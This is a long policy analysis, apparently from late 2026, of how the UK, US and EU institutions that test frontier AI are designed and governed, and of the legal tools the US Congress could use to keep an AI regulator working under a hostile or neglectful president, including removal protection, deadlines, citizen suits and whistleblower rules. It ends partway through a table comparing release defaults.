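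By 12 October, after talks with the US government and the companies, the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Narayan's warning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A friendly government at home could not protect the institute from a decision made abroad. A British law requiring access would have given the companies a reason to resist an informal White House request, because they could have lost British customers by refusing the institute. Such a law, like the EU's powers, would help much less if Washington used export controls, as it did in June, because a company might then have to break American law to comply.

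### Why the institute has kept its support

Three prime ministers from two parties have backed the institute, though its leadership has been less settled than its funding. According to *AI Security Institute*, a wiki article, Adam Beaumont was interim director in early 2026, and de Zoete had the job by September. Replacing an interim director is routine, however, whereas the White House forced out the US center's director after four days.

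Companies have little reason to fight an institute that cannot block their products. The trade association techUK even asked the government to give the institute more money, according to its *Budget Bytes*. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the US center can't block products either, and ABC News reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

The institute is also useful to ministers. It has worked with Britain's cybersecurity agency on advice about defending against frontier models, and its testing gives Britain some influence over an industry based mainly in the United States and China. Its emphasis on security probably helps too, since both main parties support that work.

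The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a Financial Times assessment that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham's plans when he took office. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he had to be persuaded to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet. His interest grew in November after a cyberattack on the welfare department, which he said AI tools had enabled, and a letter in which the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

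Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs and asked the institute to publish it. A less sympathetic prime minister could have kept it private, as the US administration has reportedly done with the center's assessments of leading models.

### The EU AI Office's powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which created it by its own decision in January 2024. The EU's AI Act, adopted later that year, gives the Commission powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the Office uses those powers on the Commission's behalf. These companies have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

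The European Commission can now demand documents, require access to a model and evaluate it, order a company to fix problems, and have a model taken off the market, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Meta has not signed the voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act, but it still has to obey the Act.

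The Office first used these powers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the models itself.

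The EU AI Office has limited capacity to enforce the AI Act. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, but outside advisers can't replace full-time testers.

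The Office also relies on people reporting problems, which McCubbins and Schwartz called fire-alarm oversight. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Reports about those duties come from whistleblowers, who can remain anonymous, and from companies that build products on the models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post.

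### Late governments and postponed rules

National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, and the Act requires them to act independently. Member states had to designate these authorities by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point. Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission, but the low number suggests that a government can easily delay a law it has accepted. The delays mostly did not affect frontier models, because the AI Office supervises their providers directly.

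The Commission proposed a simplification package, the AI Omnibus, in November 2025, and lawmakers adopted it in 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that, from 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on time.

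### Who can block or dilute enforcement

The Commission can weaken enforcement most easily by not opening cases. EU law forbids commissioners to take instructions from national governments, but the AI Office has no similar protection from the Commission. Commissioners responsible for trade or industry could therefore argue against a fine that the Office's experts support.

The European Parliament can question commissioners and put pressure on their budget, but it cannot order them to fine a company. It can dismiss the entire Commission with a two-thirds vote, which is too drastic a response to one neglected AI case. Parliament or a member state can also sue the Commission for failing to act, although the Commission's discretion over which cases to pursue would make the suit hard to win.

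National governments cannot veto a Commission fine either, but they can understaff their own authorities or try to change the Act. An amendment normally needs a Commission proposal and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, where the governments vote. That makes the law hard to weaken when the three disagree, though they did agree on a delay in the Omnibus. Companies can also challenge decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce a fine.

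Pressure from Washington may matter more than any of these formal powers. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. A Commission official told Soares that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with AI companies. This may be a sensible way to begin, but a Commission afraid of US tariffs could say the same thing. Publishing how many models the Office has evaluated and how many problems companies have fixed would make it easier to tell which explanation is right.

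### Design and politics compared

| | US center | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | Commerce Department decision | Government decision | Commission decision, with enforcement powers in the AI Act |
| Control of leadership | Commerce Department and White House | Prime minister and other ministers | Commission |
| Money | $10 million a year | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |
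| Power to compel | None | None | Information, access to models, corrective measures and fines |

The US and UK bodies differ mainly in funding, which politicians control, so their legal design can't explain why the British institute has done better. Friendlier politics is the more likely reason, although Britain also has fewer large AI companies to protect. If Congress copied the institute's structure, the US body would not gain the political support that has kept the British one going.

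The EU's power to compel companies is part of its legal design and would remain under a Commission that cared less about AI safety. Its use still depends on politics, and the first information requests don't provide enough evidence to judge whether it will be used. The AI Act also makes some changes slower and more visible. EU lawmakers had to pass a new law to postpone the high-risk rules, whereas Burnham moved the British institute to another department in his first week.

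## Court rulings on what independence Congress may still grant

Congress could give an American AI authority powers like those of the EU AI Office, but it could not stop the president from dismissing the person who uses them. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices decided this in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Congress still has weaker ways to limit a president's control, most of which depend on other court rulings.

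### The end of Humphrey's Executor

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. By law, a president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these grounds and wrote that keeping the two commissioners would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, because the Supreme Court had upheld the same provision 90 years earlier.

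That earlier case, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), also began with a dismissal from the FTC. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who opposed his policies. The Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power", because it helped Congress by investigating and filling in the details of laws, and helped the courts by hearing cases. Congress could therefore limit the reasons for dismissing its members. Over the following decades Congress created dozens of agencies on this basis.

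Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion in *Slaughter* overrules *Humphrey's Executor*. It starts from Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to a single president. Nobody can carry out all the laws alone, so officials act on the president's behalf, and Roberts argues that the president can answer for their actions only if he can dismiss them. He also relies on the First Congress, which created the first departments in 1789 on the understanding that the president could remove their heads, and on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court let a president fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

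The majority thought the FTC clearly exercised executive power, since it writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies, sometimes for billions of dollars. In the majority's view, an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. An AI authority that set testing rules and fined developers would clearly meet this description.

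Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent joined by two other justices, argues that because the Constitution does not mention removal, it leaves the question to Congress and the presidents who sign its laws, more than a dozen of whom had accepted the arrangement. She also reads *Myers* more narrowly, because the law in that case gave the Senate a share in dismissals instead of listing permitted reasons. Her most useful point for someone designing an agency is that other safeguards depend on removal protection. Without it, a president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing the other party's members, and a seven-year term offers little security because the president can end it at any time.

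When the Court has struck down removal protection, it has usually left the rest of the statute in force. If Congress agreed to give an AI authority the power to halt models only because its head would be independent, such a ruling could leave that power in place under the president's control. Drafters could avoid this by writing a fallback into the statute, for example that the authority needs a judge's approval to halt a model if a court strikes down its removal protection.

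Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wrote separately that Congress can grant a president a power by simple majority but needs two thirds of each chamber to take it back, because a president who wants to keep the power will veto the repeal. An expiry date would solve this problem because the power would lapse without a vote, but it would also let a hostile president end the power by vetoing its renewal.

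### Exceptions the Court left open

The majority accepted that some bodies exercise no executive power, and said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. It cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which distinguished gathering information from going to court to enforce the law. A body that tested AI models and reported to Congress might therefore keep leaders whom the president cannot fire at will, as long as another body made the rules and imposed the penalties.

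Congressional committees can subpoena documents, so a body working for Congress could probably get a similar power. Compulsory testing would be harder to defend because testing a company's unreleased model goes well beyond collecting documents, and the Court has not said whether a body without executive power could require it.

The Court also left open the question of specialized courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court. Congress could try to create a similar court, with judges protected from removal, to hear developers' appeals against orders halting their models. This would help a company that the president wanted to punish, but not if the problem were a regulator that never issues an order. The new court might also be struck down. Sotomayor notes that the majority treats agencies' decisions in individual cases as executive power, and she asks why these specialized courts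 would be different.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

In August 2025, Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, five days after a housing official accused her on social media of committing mortgage fraud before she took office. No president had tried to fire a governor in the central bank's 111 years. By law, governors serve 14-year terms and the president can remove them only "for cause".

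In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court refused by 5 to 4 to let Trump's dismissal of Cook take effect while her lawsuit continued. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, and Trump's social media post demanding her resignation provided none of these. The Court also held that judges can review whether a president has a good enough reason for a dismissal. It said only that the reason must be substantial, so Trump could hold a proper hearing and try again, as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* notes.

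The majority upheld the governors' protection mainly because of history. The founders had kept the First Bank of the United States out of the president's control, and Congress did the same with the Second Bank in 1816. They feared people would lose confidence in the currency if politicians were suspected of manipulating it. Roberts wrote that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition, although it is much more powerful than the early banks.

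### Whether an AI regulator could fit the exception

Congress could give an AI authority the Federal Reserve's structure, with its own income, long terms of office and regional laboratories partly owned by industry, but it could not give it the history that the Court relied on in *Cook*. The Court used the history of the early banks to decide whether Congress could require a reason for dismissal at all. It used the Federal Reserve's unusual structure to decide how strong that reason has to be. An AI authority would most resemble the regulators of nuclear power, drugs and consumer products. Sotomayor lists the nuclear and consumer product commissions among those that *Slaughter* will probably bring under presidential control.

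Congress could instead give the job to the Federal Reserve. The Court anticipated this and wrote in a footnote that it was not suggesting Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has very little to do with monetary policy. Under its existing powers, the Federal Reserve could probably examine how banks use frontier models, but that would not cover the models' developers.

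It is reasonable to argue that AI deserves the same treatment. A president may want an impressive model released before an election even if testing is unfinished, just as a president may want low interest rates then even if they cause inflation later. Sotomayor asks why the logic of independence should stop at monetary policy. But only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, and Kavanaugh also relied on the special history of central banking. An AI exception would need a vote from at least one of them or from a justice who dissented in *Cook*.

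### The case for presidential control

Voters can replace a president but not a commissioner, and few could name one. Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that having several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If an independent five-member board failed to test a model that later caused a disaster, the members could blame each other, the president could blame the board, and Congress could blame both the board and the president. The Zurich experiment on delegation supports this worry, since people who handed an unfair choice to someone else escaped most of the punishment. A president who can dismiss the regulator has a much weaker excuse for its failures.

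Independence can also protect officials who oppose their agency's mission. According to Gorsuch, Humphrey had close ties to lumber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation, and his main qualification seems to have been loyalty to the Republican Party. While serving on the FTC, he called it "an instrument of oppression". Removal protection thus shielded him from a president who wanted more regulation. If Trump filled a new AI commission in 2027 with people who opposed its mission, members with seven-year terms could obstruct his successors until 2034.

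An agency independent of the president may answer to Congress instead. The majority quotes a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, which argued that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over it. Feinstein's data on oversight hearings suggest the opposite for the House, but an agency that answered to neither the president nor Congress would be even less accountable.

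Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* describes how the Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued Leachco, a small Oklahoma company, for four years over an alleged product hazard. After a full trial, the agency's own judge sided with the company. The commission eventually dropped the case, but first it erased the judge's ruling so that later defendants could not use it. The foundation represents businesses against regulators, and Leachco was its client. One case can't show how common such treatment is, but it's easy to see why Leachco would want an elected official to be able to step in.

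Speed also matters. If a model were attacking power grids, the government would have to coordinate intelligence agencies, the military and the developer within hours. A president can do that, but a board that needs three votes might not be able to meet in time.

### The case for insulation

The accountability argument fits AI testing poorly, because it assumes that voters can see what a regulator does and will vote based on it. Few voters would notice a missed safety test, and Healy and Malhotra found no sign that voters reward preparedness, so a president who neglects AI testing would have little to fear from them before an accident. A president in a second term cannot run again in any case.

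Sotomayor accepts that accountability matters but argues that stable government and fair treatment matter too. An official who can be fired at any moment has a reason to favor the president's friends and punish his critics. Gorsuch shares this worry, though he voted with the majority. He imagines a business that survives one agency's investigation, then faces a hostile rule from a second agency and prosecution for a new crime that a third has announced. Frontier developers are already close to this position, because the FTC chairman who is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI also helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

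Removal protection also took less control from presidents than the majority implies. They could still choose the FTC's chair, shape its budget and dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. Sotomayor points out that the commission's priorities changed under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. The old system therefore gave voters some influence over the FTC while making it harder to turn the commission against a particular company.

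Presidential control of an AI authority is easier to justify in an emergency than for routine testing. A statute could therefore let a presidential appointee decide whether to halt a model, while a more independent body chooses which tests to run and publishes the results. That body would also fit the exception for bodies that only gather information.

### White House review

Trump began taking control of independent agencies before the Court ruled. An executive order of 18 February 2025 required them to send significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, as ordinary agencies already did. The order also lets the White House budget office adjust how the agencies spend money, and makes the president's and attorney general's readings of the law binding on everyone in the executive branch. It exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of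 banks.

Before *Slaughter*, the head of an independent agency could, at least in theory, have resisted the order without losing the job. Congress could still try to exempt an AI authority by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies. An exemption would be harder to defend than such rules because it restricts the president instead of the agency. Even if the exemption survived, the White House could still give the authority's head the same instructions by telephone.

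### Funding and private bodies

Congress can fund an authority outside the annual budget. Payday lenders argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve violated the Constitution's rule on appropriations, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument 7–2 in *CFPB v. CFSA* (2024). A law satisfies the rule if it names a source of public money and the purposes for spending it. A law that funds an AI regulator through fees from developers should pass this test easily.

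The ruling protects the bureau's funding from a constitutional challenge, but not from Congress or the bureau's own leadership. In 2025 Congress lowered the cap on that funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. It used a budget reconciliation law, which cannot be filibustered. Later that year, the bureau's acting head showed that an official who opposes the mission can stop asking for the money.

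*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. A private company estimates how much telecom companies must pay into it, and the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. The Court upheld this arrangement 6 to 3, because Congress had given the commission enough guidance and the private company only advised it.

An AI authority could therefore let private laboratories test models and propose standards, as long as it reviewed their work and made the binding decisions itself. The president would still have influence over those decisions, because he can dismiss the person who makes them. Some proposals for private verifiers try to reduce this dependence on the president by giving states or courts a larger role.

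### Precise statutory wording

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. This makes it harder for a hostile agency head to narrow the agency's duties by reinterpreting the law. If the head of an AI authority claimed that "model" did not include systems that act as agents, a court would not have to defer to that reading, but it could reject the reading only if someone were able to sue.

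Congress can still give an agency discretion if it does so explicitly, and courts then check whether the agency has stayed within its limits. This matters for thresholds based on training computation, which soon go out of date. Congress could define the regulator's powers precisely and expressly let it adjust the threshold within limits, provided it publishes its reasons.

The authority's most forceful powers need to be spelled out clearly in the statute. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency claiming an extraordinary power must point to clear permission from Congress. Stopping the release of a product used by hundreds of millions of people could well count as extraordinary. A general duty to "ensure AI safety" would probably not be enough to authorize it. A section specifying when the authority may halt a model, and for how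 long, would be much more likely to survive a challenge.

Gorsuch wants the Court to apply such doctrines more strictly now that presidents control formerly independent agencies. If other justices agree, vague mandates will become riskier. Precise wording also helps against abuse, because a company can compare the president's actions with a specific standard. It helps less against neglect, unless the statute specifies what the authority must do as well as what it may do.

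### Appointments and staff

The Senate can still refuse to confirm a nominee, as Roberts states explicitly in his opinion. The Congressional Research Service adds that Congress could also require confirmation for lower-ranking officials. An AI statute could, for example, require it for a chief evaluator. Requiring confirmation for more posts would give the Senate more influence over who serves, but a neglectful president could then leave more posts empty.

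Congress can also set qualifications for appointees, which *Myers* allowed as long as the president keeps a real choice. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have experience in emergency management and at least five years of executive leadership. President George W. Bush signed the law but objected that the requirement excluded too many good candidates. An AI statute could require technical experience and bar people with recent financial ties to a developer, but a president could still nominate a qualified person who opposed the authority's mission.

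If Congress chooses a board, it can require a quorum or a supermajority. The Congressional Research Service notes that when the president's party has only a bare majority of the seats, a supermajority rule would let the minority veto any action. That veto would make it harder to punish a disfavored developer. But the president could dismiss the minority members and leave the board unable to act, like the Federal Election Commission.

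The position of career staff is less certain. Civil service law protects most federal employees from arbitrary dismissal but exempts those who make or advocate policy. Gorsuch notes that in 2026 the administration extended this exemption to tens of thousands more positions. An AI statute could state that technical evaluators do not make policy, which would at least make them harder to reclassify.

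In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court did not say whether the Constitution still allows such protections. The justices did not overrule an 1886 decision that lets Congress protect lower-ranking officers appointed by a department head. But the majority also quoted James Madison's view that even the lowest officers should depend on the president. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was exceptionally broad. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, expects litigants to argue that the president's removal power extends to these employees too.

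### Reports that bypass the White House

Some laws let agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, send testimony, budget requests or reports to Congress without asking the White House first. A similar law for an AI authority could require it to report which models it had tested, its main findings and which models it had decided not to test. Committees would then learn about neglect without fighting for documents.

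The Justice Department has argued under presidents of both parties that these laws can interfere with the president's control of the executive branch, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question. *Slaughter* strengthens the department's argument because it stresses the president's "general administrative control", while *Buckley* helps Congress because it treats supplying information as an aid to lawmaking. The duty would be easier to defend if it covered test results and dates instead of policy advice.

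A president could still dismiss an agency head who sent an unwelcome report, or have officials classify the findings. Fixed reporting dates would make such interference easier to notice, because a committee would know when a report was missing.

| Tool | Legal standing in December 2026 | What a hostile president can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Removal protection for the head | Unconstitutional if the authority exercises executive power | Dismiss the head at any time |
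| An independent body that only tests and informs | Possible under an exception the Court left open | Veto the bill that creates it, or keep agencies from sharing data with it |
| Funding outside appropriations | Upheld in *CFPB v. CFSA* | Appoint a head who does not request or spend the money |
| Private bodies under public supervision | Upheld in *Consumers' Research* if the agency makes the decisions | Appoint a head who ignores their findings |
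| A precise mandate | Strengthened by *Loper Bright*; essential for major powers | Leave the powers unused |
| Senate confirmation | Secure | Leave the post empty or use an acting head |
| Qualifications for office | Lawful if the president keeps a real choice | Choose a qualified opponent of the mission |
| Quorum and supermajority rules | Probably lawful | Dismiss members until the board cannot act |
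| Civil service protection | Supported by an 1886 precedent, but open to challenge | Reclassify, relocate or lay off staff |
| Exemption from White House review | Untested since *Slaughter* | Give instructions informally and dismiss a head who refuses |
| Direct reports to Congress | Disputed, with no Supreme Court ruling | Dismiss the head or classify the findings |

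## Legal duties that make inaction visible or costly

A precise mandate does little against a neglectful president, because US courts rarely order an agency to use its powers. Congress can make such orders more likely by setting deadlines for an agency's duties and giving someone the right to sue if the agency misses them. It can also write a rule that takes effect if the agency is late.

### Why courts seldom review inaction

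The main obstacle to challenging a regulator's inaction in court is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing lethal injection had asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for executions. The agency refused, and the Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. It reasoned that an agency cannot pursue every violation and knows better than a judge how to use its resources. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but thought courts should review such refusals, with some deference to the agency.

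Congress can overcome the presumption by telling the agency when to act. The Court pointed to a labor law under which the secretary of labor "shall investigate" a complaint about a union election and "shall" sue on finding probable cause. It also left open whether judges could step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. Such abandonment is hard to prove. A Justice Department brief describes a case in which an appeals court dismissed a challenge to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to take enforcement action. The court found no usable standard in the statute or the commission's regulations, and it rejected the claim of abandonment. If the head of an AI authority quietly shelved cases without announcing a policy, that would be even harder to challenge.

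U.S. courts can compel a federal agency to act only when the law requires a discrete action. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a lawsuit against an agency that had allowed off-road vehicles onto land it had a duty not to "impair", because the agency had discretion over how to protect the land. A law that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to write certain rules, however, would have let a judge order it to issue them promptly, though not decide their content. A duty to "ensure that frontier models are safe" would therefore be almost impossible to enforce in court, and much harder to enforce than a duty to publish an evaluation of each frontier model within 60 days of receiving it.

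If a law requires an action but sets no date, courts ask whether the delay is unreasonable. They usually apply the TRAC factors, from the 1984 appeals court case *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*. Judges look for a "rule of reason" behind the agency's timing and consider any timetable Congress has indicated. They are less patient when health is at stake, and they can find a delay unreasonable without finding bad faith. They also weigh the harm from delay against the other work the agency would have to postpone. A hostile president could exploit this last factor by cutting the AI authority's staff and then having the authority's lawyers argue that testing one model would delay the rest.

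*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the best-known case in which the Supreme Court overturned a refusal to act. Environmental groups had petitioned the EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and the agency refused in 2003. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that judges can review a refusal to make a rule, though with great deference, because such refusals are rarer than decisions not to enforce, usually depend on legal questions and come with a public explanation. It overturned this refusal because the EPA's reasons had little to do with the statute's question of whether the gases endanger health or welfare. The agency did not formally answer that question until December 2009, ten years after the petition and under a different president.

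*Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, a Harvard Law Review comment, notes that the Supreme Court has never set out complete guidelines for reviewing inaction. An AI statute therefore shouldn't rely on judges to supply the missing guidelines.

### Deadlines that outsiders can enforce

Many environmental laws let private citizens sue an agency that misses a mandatory deadline. Under the Clean Air Act, the process works roughly like this:

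1. Congress requires the EPA to take a specific action by a specific date.
2. If the EPA misses the date, anyone with a sufficient injury can give it 60 days' notice of a lawsuit.
3. If the EPA still hasn't acted, that person can sue, and the judge can set a new deadline or approve one that both sides accept.
4. Officials who ignore the judge's order risk being held in contempt of court.

The injury requirement comes from the Constitution, so Congress can't waive it. Someone worried about an untested AI model would struggle to show a concrete injury before an accident. A legal right to see the test results might help. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over the Federal Election Commission's refusal to act because the refusal deprived them of information they said the law entitled them to. More recent rulings generally also require people to show that the missing information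 harmed them.

A recent disclosure law shows why Congress should include a right to sue from the start. The first Epstein Files Transparency Act, which Trump signed in November 2025, required the Justice Department to release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein but gave nobody the right to sue if it didn't. Freedom Bunker's *Senate Sends Epstein Files Act II To Trump Unanimously* (2026) reports that the department released about 3.5 million pages but has not published some 2.5 million more. On 2 December 2026 Congress finished passing a second bill that would let victims, state prosecutors and members of Congress sue. The House had approved it by 419 to 4, and the White House would not say whether Trump would sign it. Supporters of AI testing could not count on majorities that large to add a right to sue later.

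Lawsuits are also slow. If a plaintiff has to give 60 days' notice and then spend perhaps a year in court, a frontier model could be obsolete before a judge orders the authority to test it. Enforceable deadlines are more useful for the authority's general rules and regular reports than for tests of individual models.

Enforceable duties also let litigants influence the agency's priorities, which was one of the Court's concerns in *Heckler*. A group with good lawyers could make an AI authority finish a report on a low-risk model before examining a more dangerous one. Congress could reduce this problem by making only a few essential duties enforceable and by letting the authority postpone a deadline once if it publishes its reasons.

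### Automatic rules in the hazardous waste law

Congress can avoid waiting for a judge by deciding in advance what happens if the agency misses a deadline. It did this in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, after losing confidence in the EPA's handling of toxic waste. The law required the EPA to set standards for treating hazardous wastes before companies could bury them, and divided most of them into three groups with deadlines in August 1988, June 1989 and May 1990.

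If the EPA missed either of the first two deadlines, companies could keep burying the wastes if they met certain conditions, including certifying that they had no practical way to treat the wastes. Lawyers called this the "soft hammer". After May 1990, the "hard hammer" would ban land disposal of any listed waste that still had no standard.

The EPA left some wastes in the earlier groups without standards, so the soft hammer applied to them. It issued the last major set of standards in May 1990, on the deadline. The threat of a ban probably helped because companies, which often benefit when a regulator is late, needed the EPA to finish.

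The results were less impressive than the dates suggest. The EPA could postpone a restriction for up to two years if the country lacked enough treatment capacity, and the agency often did so. In 1992 an appeals court struck down part of the 1990 rule because it let companies dilute some wastes without treating them adequately. The ruling may support the objection that deadlines produce poor rules, although the EPA could have made the same mistake with more time. Carpenter and colleagues have stronger evidence from the FDA, where drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA disputed that finding.

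A similar law for AI could require an outside evaluation before any frontier model is released if the authority misses a deadline for issuing testing standards. This automatic rule has to work without the authority's help, since a neglectful president may leave the authority without staff. It also has to be strict enough that companies would prefer the authority's own standards.

A hostile agency head could still avoid the automatic rule by issuing a very weak standard on time. The 1984 law dealt with this by requiring treatment that substantially reduced a waste's toxicity or ability to spread, and the court used that requirement to reject part of the EPA's rule. An equivalent minimum for AI tests would be hard to write while experts disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities.

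### A published decision either way

Congress can also require the authority to publish a reasoned decision whether it acts or not. For example, if an evaluation shows that a model meets a danger criterion listed in the statute, the authority could be required to order a repair or explain why none is needed within 14 days. A court could then review the written decision against that criterion.

If a duty to act begins only when an AI authority itself makes a finding of danger, the authority could avoid the duty by never making that finding. The Harvard Law Review comment concerns a similar duty in a 2014 case about antibiotics in animal feed, in which an appeals court upheld the FDA's decision not to withdraw its approval of potentially dangerous drugs. The FDA had proposed withdrawing some approvals in 1977 but never held the hearings. The court held that the duty to withdraw approval would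 apply only after a hearing and a formal finding that the drugs had not been shown to be safe.

A safer trigger would be an event the authority does not control, such as a developer submitting a model or an outside evaluator reporting a danger. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent threat to the Commerce Department.

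A duty to explain is weaker against an agency head who can write a plausible explanation, because judges usually defer to agencies on technical questions. But the duty would still leave a signed record for congressional committees, and after an accident the head could not claim that nobody had raised the problem.

### The 180-day route to court

An authority also depends on people inside AI companies to report problems. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they protect reports of illegal conduct, and the dangers that worried him were not yet illegal.

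The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan bill from 2025, would protect workers who report a company's failure to respond to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed. They could report it to managers, regulators, the Justice Department or Congress, so a hostile AI authority would not be their only option. If the company retaliated, the process would have four steps:

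1. The worker files a complaint with the Labor Department.
2. The department has 180 days to issue a final decision.
3. If it doesn't, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith, the worker can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury.
4. A worker who wins gets their job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

A worker who complained on 1 March 2027 could therefore go to court from the end of August, even if the department had never opened the file. An employment contract could not waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

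Asterisk points out that a hostile department could issue a rushed decision within the 180 days to keep the worker out of court. The department's usual procedure would make this harder. OSHA (2025), the Labor Department agency that investigates such complaints, describes the steps under a money-laundering law: an investigation, a fresh hearing before an administrative judge, a review board and then a court. If AI complaints followed the same path, a worker could contest a quick rejection by the investigators, and the department would have to finish the later stages within the 180 days as well.

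The bill would protect whistleblowers but would not require anyone to act on their warnings. It appears to be written for private employers, so testers at the federal center would probably have to rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. That law sends many appeals to the Merit Systems Protection Board, one of the boards that lost its quorum in 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

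### What happens when an evaluation is late

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the federal testing center evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The center could recommend changes but could not block a release. If the center missed its deadline because of limited staff, hardware or other constraints, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that whether the plan would work depends mainly on this default. The requirement would be weakest when the center was most overloaded. Developers would have to publish the center's findings and their own response, but a late evaluation might leave little to publish. They could also be held liable for severe harm, but only after it had happened. Khan accepts as legitimate the plan's aim of not giving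 one government office control over what companies can release.

The opposite default forbids release until the authority clears the model. To compare the two defaults, suppose four developers each submit a model on the same day, and all four models would pass. A team needs 30 days to test one model, and the legal deadline is 60 days. The middle column adds one 30-day extension, because Khan suggests a time-limited extension as an alternative to automatic release.

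| Authority | Release allowed after day 60 | Release allowed after a 30-day extension | No release until cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams | All four tested by day 30 | All four tested by day 30 | All four tested by day 30 |
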